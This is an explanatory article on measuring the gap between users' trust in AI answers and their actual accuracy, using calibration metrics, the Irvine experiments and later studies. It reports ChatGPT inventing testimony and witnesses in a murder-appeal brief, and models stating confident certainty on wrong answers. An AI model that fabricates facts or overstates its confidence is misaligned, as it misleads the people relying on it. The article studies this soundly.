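# Mapping Where Users' Trust in AI Outputs Exceeds the Systems' Accuracy

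## What does it mean to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants?

People who use AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely know how often the answers are right, so they act on an impression. Researchers call it overtrust when that impression is more favourable than the system's accuracy justifies, and distrust when it is less favourable. The mismatch can vary by task and by group of users, so it makes sense to measure it separately for each and map where it is widest. This is useful because believing a wrong answer can do much more harm than doubting one, which usually wastes a few minutes.

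Engineers and psychologists developed the vocabulary for excessive trust before chatbots existed, for pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. With it, we can distinguish several things that people usually group together as "trusting AI". We can apply these distinctions to a recent court case.

*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes how the Santa Fe lawyer Stephen Aarons used ChatGPT in the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. Aarons gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials to summarise, and later told the court he had presumed he would get "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained made-up police testimony, nonexistent witnesses and, apparently, an invented description of the shooter's dark pants and white shirt. The New Mexico Supreme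 Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. Aarons told Reuters he had not understood the degree to which AI could "hallucinate", or present invented facts as real.

### Trust, perceived accuracy and reliance

Aarons expected the tool to serve him well, and the word "bulletproof" suggests he put the chance of a serious error close to zero. He then filed the brief without verifying it. His attitude, estimate and action can each be compared with the summary's actual quality.

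*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work starts from, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Perceived accuracy is the user's estimate of the share of a system's answers that are correct, or of the probability that one answer is correct. Reliance is what the user does with an output, such as accepting it, acting on it or handing over a task altogether.

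Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct by a stated standard on a stated set of questions. The standard matters because it can change the score. If 38 of a summary's 40 sentences are true, the system scores 95% when each sentence is graded separately, but zero on that summary when a single false sentence makes the whole summary count as wrong. The set of questions matters because accuracy on news articles is weak evidence of accuracy on trial transcripts.

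Perceived accuracy is the only one of the three facts about the user that comes in the same units as accuracy, so the trust-accuracy gap is perceived accuracy minus accuracy. Someone who believes that 90 answers in 100 are right, when 75 are, has a gap of +15 percentage points, and a positive gap means overtrust. Nobody can do the same subtraction with an attitude. Researchers usually measure attitudes with questionnaires that cover more than correctness. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that one widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) set out to make another scale, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, easier to interpret. It averages nine ratings that cover competence, benevolence, perceived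 risk and the legal or contractual protection around a technology. A respondent's score on it could rise because a new law protects customers, even if the respondent's opinion of the system's answers stays the same.

(Some philosophers object that trust in a machine is a confusion to begin with, since real trust needs a party capable of good will. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things one can trust, whether or not they should. The trust-accuracy gap survives the objection in any case, because an estimate of how often a system is right assumes nothing about its motives.)

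Lee and See use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Perceived accuracy is a belief, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Each step does not always lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or find out what it can do. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but never use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but still change their judgement on its advice. Asking people about their attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for recording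 their behaviour.

### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the two ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which they associate with monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped.

Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk.

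The most common cause of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley name is false alarms, which often arise because designers fail to account for how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A detector that never misses it, and that raises a false alarm in only 2% of normal checks, will produce about 20 false alarms for each true one. The detector is right in 98% of all checks but in only about 5% of its alarms, which are all the operator notices. An operator who starts ignoring the alarms has read the evidence correctly but may still ignore a real danger. The designer and the operator can both quote a true accuracy figure for the same device because each figure covers a different "stated set of questions", as the definition of accuracy puts it.

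Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers automate functions, or managers install the automation, without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. They say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A court or newspaper that blames only the user for accepting an error may therefore overlook the part designers and managers played.

Research on language models has mostly replaced the terms "misuse" and "disuse" with "overreliance" and "under-reliance." Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition of overreliance, which is the act of accepting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one should not. Under-reliance is the act of rejecting a correct output or not using a system that would have helped.

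Overreliance can therefore occur without overtrust. A user might correctly believe that a system is right 95% of the time and accept every answer. The trust-accuracy gap is zero, but the user still accepts 5 wrong answers in every 100, and each counts as overreliance. Whether this is foolish depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error would do. Accepting everything may be sensible for film recommendations but indefensible for a brief in a murder appeal. The fabricated witnesses do not on their own prove that Aarons overtrusted ChatGPT. His own account of what he had presumed is better evidence. The case also does not show how often ChatGPT makes things up when it summarises a trial, and without that rate nobody can say how large his error of judgement was.

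### Trust plotted against capability

The idea that trust should match what a machine can do took shape in research on automation in the 1980s. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces it to work by Muir in 1987. On this account, trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Researchers wanted to help operators in workplaces and industrial plants decide when to rely on their equipment, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026).

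Lee and See drew the idea as a diagram, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust in it on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Lee and See expect misuse from users above the line, who trust the system more than it deserves, and disuse from users below it, who trust it too little. If the vertical axis shows perceived accuracy instead of trust, and the horizontal axis shows actual accuracy instead of capability, the trust-accuracy gap is the vertical distance from the diagonal.

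Besides distance from the line, their account includes *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system answers 50% of questions correctly on its worst task, 70% on a middling one and 90% on its best, and a user estimates 68%, 70% and 72%. The user ranks the tasks correctly, but the estimates rise by only 4 points while accuracy rises by 40. The user's estimate matches the system's accuracy on the middling task but is 18 points too high on the worst task and 18 points too low on the best, so one nearly flat set of estimates produces both overtrust and undertrust.

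*Specificity* concerns what a person's trust attaches to. Functional specificity is high when trust varies across a system's functions and modes, and low when the person has a single opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with the system's performance from moment to moment, and low when it reflects only the long-run record. The Royal Majesty grounding can be read as a failure of temporal specificity. The crew's confidence in the navigation system may have been reasonable on an ordinary day, but it persisted for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned.

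Low specificity and low resolution often occur together, because a person with one opinion of a whole system trusts it equally on its best and worst tasks. But a user can also hold separate opinions about, say, translation and tax questions, and trust the system more on the task it does less accurately.

### Why a single trust score cannot locate the problem

Suppose that a legal research product does two jobs, and that its users put an equal number of questions to each. It explains legal terms, which it gets right 95% of the time, and it cites court decisions in support of an argument, which it gets right 65% of the time. Its users believe that it is right 80% of the time, whatever they ask. (All of these figures are invented.)

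| Task | Perceived accuracy | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining legal terms | 80% | 95% | −15 points |
| Citing court decisions | 80% | 65% | +15 points |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The users in the bottom row trust the product too much on one task and too little on the other. These errors cancel, so the users look perfectly calibrated overall.

Because of this cancellation, users can miss errors they could have caught. Suppose they ask for 100 explanations and 100 citations, and the product gets 5 explanations and 35 citations wrong. If they check a random fifth of the answers, and each check reveals any error, they will catch on average 1 wrong explanation and 7 wrong citations, and miss the other 32 errors. If they spent the same 40 checks on citations alone, they would catch 14 errors on average and miss 26. They wouldn't have to work harder or become more suspicious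 in general, but they would need to know that most of the errors are in the citations, which an overall figure of 80% doesn't show.

The pooled gap also depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten questions were about citations, pooled accuracy would fall to 68% and the pooled gap would rise from zero to +12 points, even if neither the product's accuracy nor users' trust had changed on any type of question. A company that tracked only the pooled gap might wrongly conclude that its customers had become more credulous.

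Questionnaires about AI in general are even less useful for locating where trust exceeds accuracy. Everett and colleagues say that the question "Do people trust AI?" needs to be replaced with "Trust which AI to do what?" Lee and See make a similar observation about trust between people, where general trust does not seem to be reliably related to trust in a specific party.

### One text box, many levels of accuracy

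Older automation made it somewhat easier for users to decide how much to trust each function. An autopilot, a smoke alarm and a paper-mill controller each do a fairly narrow job, and the operator can usually see which device or mode is running. A chatbot takes requests for a recipe, a drug dose, a translation and a legal citation through the same text box, with no label showing which tasks it does well and which it does badly. Users have to work that out themselves, and what they learn may go out of date because a provider can change the model without changing the interface.

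The form of an answer also gives users little help in judging its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so users may mistake polish for reliability. They also warn of an "illusion of universal competence", in which a system's versatility hides its weakness in particular subjects. In Lee and See's terms, this is likely to produce trust with low resolution, because accuracy varies while the cues users see hardly do. The invented testimony in Aarons's brief evidently looked real enough to go into a court filing.

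A more basic difficulty is that people ask chatbots many questions that have no agreed answer. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond its original setting. It assumes that someone can say which outputs are correct, that the reference point is stable, and that the decision's goals and options are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left-hand path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the answer was well placed, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. In longer exchanges, the system may also change what the user wants, which changes the benchmark for judging its answers.

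Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful where the problem is well defined. Many questions people ask AI systems are: whether two drugs interact, whether a court decision exists, whether a witness said what a summary attributes to them. The trust-accuracy gap has a definite value for these questions, but not for whether to leave a marriage or a job. A person can still rely too heavily on a chatbot in making such a decision, and the delegation half of the definition of overreliance still applies.

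## How is users' confidence in AI answers compared with accuracy?

When a question has an agreed answer, researchers can measure the gap between trust and accuracy directly. They grade a set of answers from an AI system, then show the answers to participants without the grades and ask how likely each one is to be correct, from 0% to 100%. This measures people's confidence in the system's answers, which is separate from their confidence in their own answers after consulting the system.

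It is hard to tell whether a single confidence rating of 80% is too high or too low, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group similar ratings into bins, such as 75% to 85%, and calculate the share of correct answers in each bin. If participants rated 200 answers at about 80% and 160 were right, the ratings in that bin were well calibrated.

In some experiments, participants give only a yes or no when asked whether an AI answer is correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of the AI answers were correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, is the percentage of answers participants judged correct minus 50. A yes is easier to give than a probability, but it doesn't show whether the participant was 55% sure or certain.

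Probabilities are also an imperfect measure of confidence, because people may not report exactly what they believe. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that a rating that looks too high or too low can be the best choice given what the rater stands to win or lose. For example, a participant who dreads being confidently wrong has a reason to lower every rating.

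### How to read a calibration diagram

A calibration diagram plots one point for each bin, with the average rating on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated. A point below it shows overtrust, because the answers were right less often than people thought, and a point above it shows undertrust. Lee and See's diagram puts trust on the vertical axis, so overtrust appears above the line, and it helps to check the axes before comparing the two diagrams.

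The slope of the points matters as well as their distance from the diagonal. If answers that people rated at 90% were right no more often than answers they rated at 50%, the points form a flat line, and the ratings contain no information about which answers were right. Many diagrams also include a small histogram of the number of ratings in each bin, because a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few ratings.

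### Signed gap, calibration error and discrimination

Three numbers summarise such a diagram. Let $N$ be the number of ratings, $c_i$ the rating of answer $i$ written as a fraction, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed gap is

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)$$

or the average rating minus the share correct, which is the trust-accuracy gap.

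Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin and ignores the direction of the difference. With $M$ bins, where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ ratings,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

where $\text{conf}_m$ is the average rating in the bin and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of its answers that were correct.

The third number, AUC (area under the curve), measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. Score 1 if the right answer got the higher rating, one half if the two ratings were equal, and 0 otherwise. AUC is the average score over all the pairs:

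$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

where $N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose a user rates 100 answers as follows.

| Rating | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Rating minus share correct |
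|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | +30 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The average rating is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, and 60 of the 100 answers are right, so the signed gap is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The two figures are equal because neither bin shows undertrust. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, because it averages the absolute gap in each bin, so overtrust in one bin can't cancel undertrust in another.

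AUC compares each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. In 36 × 16 = 576 pairs, the user gave the right answer 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. In 24 × 24 = 576 pairs, the user did the reverse. The remaining 1,248 pairs are ties, which count as half, so AUC is (576 + 624) / 2,400 = 0.5. The answers the user felt much surer of were no more likely to be right than the others.

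Suppose a different user rates 50 answers at 90%, of which 40 are right, and another 50 at 50%, of which 30 are right. The average rating and the accuracy are both 70%, so the signed gap is zero. But the ratings are 10 points too high in the first bin and 10 points too low in the second, so ECE is 0.10. AUC is about 0.62 because the user has some sense of which answers are more likely to be right, though the ratings exaggerate the difference.

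This kind of cancellation occurs in real data. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 554 of its own choices in a task with images. The model's raw confidence averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were correct. A standard rescaling brought the signed gap down to −0.003, which looks nearly perfect, yet ECE was still 0.157. AUC hardly changed, going from 0.644 to 0.623.

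Good calibration does not imply good discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who gave 60% to all 100 answers in the first example would be perfectly calibrated, with a signed gap and an ECE of zero, but would have an AUC of 0.5 and no idea which answers to check. Someone who gave 100% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would have a signed gap of +0.36 but an AUC of 1, and could catch every error by checking the answers they rated below 100%. A general warning that the system makes mistakes might improve calibration by lowering all the ratings, but it would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

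A model needs confidence scores with a high AUC to filter out errors without losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds the answers it is least confident in until the error rate falls to 5%. If its confidence has an AUC of 0.71, it must withhold 52% of its correct answers to reach that rate. Even at 0.85, it must withhold about 28%.

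### Small samples inflate the calibration error

ECE needs more data than the other two numbers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated user rates ten answers at 70%. On average seven will be right, but the number will often be five, six, eight or nine, and the percentage right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. Because ECE ignores direction, these chance differences don't cancel out across bins, and a perfectly calibrated user can appear badly calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate of ECE is too high for this reason. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the size of the bias also depends on accuracy, so a difference in ECE between easy and hard questions may be partly due to this bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration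 metrics* (2025) describes corrected versions that subtract an estimate of the chance error.

Using fewer, wider bins can instead make ECE too low. If a single bin held all 100 ratings of the user who exaggerates, its average rating and accuracy would both be 70%, and ECE would drop from 0.10 to zero. The signed gap needs no bins and has neither problem, which is a good reason to report it alongside ECE.

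### The Irvine experiments

The most thorough application of these measures to large language models (LLMs) is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Mark Steyvers said in UC Irvine's announcement (2025).

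The experiments compared the models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of the probability that those answers were correct. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, from A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". People saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the model's probabilities.

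OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with 35 in each of ten subjects. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model. GPT-4o mini, which the study calls GPT-4o although it is a smaller model, answered 336 trivia questions. The participants were 301 native English speakers living in the United States, who each rated 40 answers. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations, and the other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and stated certainty.

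With default explanations, the results were as follows.

| Model and questions | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, people's ratings | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, where coin-flipping would manage 50%. The models' own confidence did so about 75% to 78% of the time. (The AUC formula printed in the study gives ties no credit at all, which would turn the 0.5 of the worked example into 0.24. Reading 0.5 as chance, as Steyvers and colleagues do, requires the half point.)

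The calibration evidence that users overestimate accuracy is considerably stronger for multiple-choice questions than for trivia. On multiple-choice questions, people's ratings were off by 26 to 29 points on average, mainly because they were too high. On trivia, people were only slightly worse calibrated than the model (0.165 against 0.141). Steyvers and colleagues nevertheless write that users consistently overestimated accuracy across all three models and both kinds of question.

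The researchers define the "calibration gap" as the difference between people's ECE and the model's, which for GPT-3.5 is 0.264 − 0.104 = 0.160. This differs from the trust-accuracy gap, and it would be zero if the model and its users were equally badly calibrated. The researchers pooled all participants to compute ECE, because 40 ratings per person were too few, but they computed AUC for each person and averaged the results. In a pooled bin, one participant's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence, so 0.264 is not the error of a typical individual.

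People who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging whether AI answers were correct. The researchers split participants by whether they expected to score above 50% on similar questions in a subject. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for those who did and 0.579 for those who didn't, a difference that may be due to chance, and the calibration errors were nearly identical. The participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so these results are weak evidence of how a physicist would judge answers on physics.

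### Longer explanations and stated certainty

The second group of participants saw nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in a long explanation, a short one, or a single sentence with no reasons. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones 24 to 34, and single sentences nine. The researchers distributed these styles evenly over the questions, so answers with "I am sure" were wrong about as often as answers with "I am not sure".

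Participants rated long explanations higher than short ones, and short ones higher than bare sentences. The extra words did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentences, and the statistical test gave moderate support for no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy.

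The stated level of certainty had a strong effect in every version of the experiment. People believed a model more when it said it was "sure" than when it said "somewhat sure", and least when it said "not sure". The effect of confident wording may be worse outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures risk by multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on its confident phrases. This risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

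It is harder to tell how much of the Irvine effect came from the words "not sure", because the prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to explain briefly why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities, and then named another option as the correct answer. A participant who gave this explanation a low rating may well have been reacting to the bad physics or the contradiction. The nine-word sentences are a better test of the wording because they contain no reasons.

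### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to stated certainty, and a model's confidence contains information about which answers are right, then people should judge the answers better when the model's wording matches its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this on the ratings they already had, keeping only those where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

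Both measures improved for all three models. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their discrimination (AUC) rose from 0.589 to 0.694. For PaLM 2, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.225 and AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.652. For GPT-4o mini, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.111 and AUC rose from 0.593 to 0.689. People still did worse than the model's own confidence, except in the calibration of the trivia ratings, but the gap in discrimination was much smaller.

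The exact size of the improvement is somewhat doubtful. No participant used a system that worded its answers this way. Over 40 questions, a person who saw "not sure" reliably attached to weak answers might learn to take it more seriously, or might get tired of it and stop reading. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.649 and its ECE was 0.203, so the average improvement was a little over half of the reported one.

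Length also complicates the comparison with default explanations. Roughly two thirds of the modified explanations were short or gave no reasons, and short explanations lower people's confidence whether or not the wording fits, so this alone could have caused some of the fall in ECE. In a supplementary experiment with 81 participants, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, with no instruction about length. After the same selection, people's AUC was 0.678 and 0.689, respectively, so the improvement in discrimination does not seem to depend on shortening the explanations.

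Better judgements about the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an option after reading the model's explanation. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. In 82% of cases they picked the same option as the model. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the ratings with matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy. On a question with four options, learning that the model is probably wrong leaves three others, and most participants had no way to choose among them. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a specialist.

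### How far the Irvine figures carry

The questions were harder for the models than a normal sample because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the model was unsure. They wanted answers at every level of model confidence. This selection lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% on the full benchmark to 55%, and GPT-4o mini's from 85% on a sample of 5,000 trivia questions to 63%. PaLM 2 was hardly affected, at 51% and 50%.

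For the trivia questions, this choice could decide whether people look too trusting or too sceptical. Suppose participants gave the answers an average rating of 75% (an invented figure). The signed gap would be +12 points on the selected questions and −10 points on the full sample. People would presumably rate an easier set of answers somewhat higher, but probably not 22 points higher, because their discrimination is so weak. Psychologists have long seen a similar pattern in people's confidence about their own knowledge, which tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. So the multiple-choice figures are decent evidence that people overrate answers to hard questions, but poor evidence about the answers people ordinarily get.

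The models' advantage in discrimination does not depend on the selection of questions. The AUC of the models' confidence on the full sets of questions was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM 2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o mini, so the selection lowered it for two of the three models.

The findings are also limited because the participants were mostly not experts and the study covered only multiple-choice questions and trivia answers with a median length of two words. A long reply about a tenancy dispute may have some true sentences and some false ones, so a single probability would not describe its accuracy well. The researchers also told the participants who rated trivia answers not to look anything up, but ordinary users can.

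All three models are also several generations old. If a newer model answers far more of the same questions correctly and people's ratings stay the same, overtrust shrinks and may even turn into undertrust. The old data cannot show whether people have become better at spotting the errors that remain.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the Irvine design with a model from 2025 or 2026. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study. In June 2025, it showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot reply on gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers wrote a right and a wrong version of each reply. The wrong gardening reply recommended watering a snake plant every day and placing it in direct sunlight, and the wrong physics reply multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

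On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), participants rated the right replies 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, a standardised difference of 0.16. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.55, even lower than in Irvine. The comparison is loose, because each person saw only one reply and because a snake plant and a blood-pressure drug are a small sample of what people ask about. The study also can't show whether participants' confidence was above or below the replies' accuracy overall, because a rating of 3 could mean a 50% chance of being right or a reply that is half right, and because the researchers set the share of wrong replies.

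Warren and colleagues did reproduce the effect of stated certainty. Many participants saw a high-confidence or low-confidence label with the reply, and the researchers attached both labels to right and wrong replies alike. Replies labelled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labelled low-confidence averaged 3.62. The label affected people's judgement about as much as whether the reply was correct.

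The effect of length is less certain. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether fifteen explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5 were correct, after planting errors in the conclusions of seven. By the researchers' estimate, participants rejected wrong explanations 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. If people simply believed longer explanations more readily, they should have rejected the short ones most often. However, each question had only one explanation, and the seven wrong ones were spread over three lengths, so a few unusually easy or hard questions could have produced the whole pattern. The Irvine researchers tested length better because they varied it on the same questions, though they used much weaker models.

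People's behaviour is consistent with the ratings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people who got no feedback were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that was always wrong and 38% of the time by one that was always right.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence also requires that confidence to be informative, and newer models vary widely in this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares eight models' stated confidence with their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that include images. All eight were overconfident on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108, so nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. The largest gap between confidence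 and accuracy was 59.6 points. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. If a product turned the stated confidence of the worst of these models directly into "I am sure", users would see confident answers that were wrong much of the time.

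## How is overreliance measured from people's decisions?

Researchers who study overreliance record people's decisions because people do not always act on their confidence ratings. Usually, a participant in an experiment answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. Here, the participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the AI is the advisor.

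Comparing a person's final answer with the one they gave without the AI shows what the AI changed. If a radiologist's final diagnosis is wrong and matches the AI's, that diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the radiologist abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI or made the same mistake independently.

### Agreement, switching and accepted errors

Suppose that the users of a product answer 100 yes-or-no questions before and after seeing its advice, with these (invented) results.

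| First answer | AI advice | Questions | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The users get 60 questions right on their own and 69 with advice. The AI alone gets 70.

*Agreement* is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can be high even when the AI has no influence. Here it is 83%, but in 50 of those 83 cases the users had given the same answer before they saw the advice.

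The *switch fraction* leaves those cases out. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer, here 33 of 50, or 66%. It doesn't distinguish the 21 switches that corrected a mistake from the 12 that introduced one.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

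If someone values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The formula doesn't include the house's actual value, so it can't show whether the revised estimate was more accurate. It also ignores direction, so someone who lowered their estimate to $150,000 after seeing the advice would get 0.5 too.

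The *error acceptance rate* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that users accept. In the example, the AI is wrong 30 times and users end up with its answer in 22 of those cases, or 73%. This is the most direct measure of overreliance as defined earlier, and it doesn't require users to give an answer before seeing the advice. But users had made 10 of those 22 mistakes before they saw any advice, so the rate overstates the AI's influence. It also ignores correct advice that users turn down, so someone who rejected all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score of zero.

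### Separating good advice from bad

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a two-part measure based only on cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people adopt correct advice when their first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

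$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

In the example, these are 21/30 = 0.7 and 8/20 = 0.4. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, because a person who keeps that answer could be relying on the AI or on themselves.

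Final accuracy alone can hide large differences between products. Suppose product B's users start from the same answers and get equally accurate advice, but are more reluctant to change their minds.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Agreement | 83% | 65% |
| Switch fraction | 66% | 30% |
| Error acceptance rate | 73% | 43% |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 12 of 30 (0.40) |
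| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 17 of 20 (0.85) |

Users end up with 31 wrong answers with either product. With product A, users had 12 of those answers right until the AI misled them, and they turned down 9 corrections. With product B, the AI misled users on only 3 answers, but they turned down 18 corrections. A warning to be more careful might help the users of A, but it could easily make things worse for the users of B.

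Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, because a high value on one may only reflect a habit of accepting or rejecting advice. Someone who switches in 30% of disagreements, without any idea of whether the advice is right, has a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. On yes-or-no questions, the two add up to 1 for a person who can't tell good advice from bad. The sum is 1.1 for product A and 1.25 for product B, so B's users are better at telling good advice from bad.

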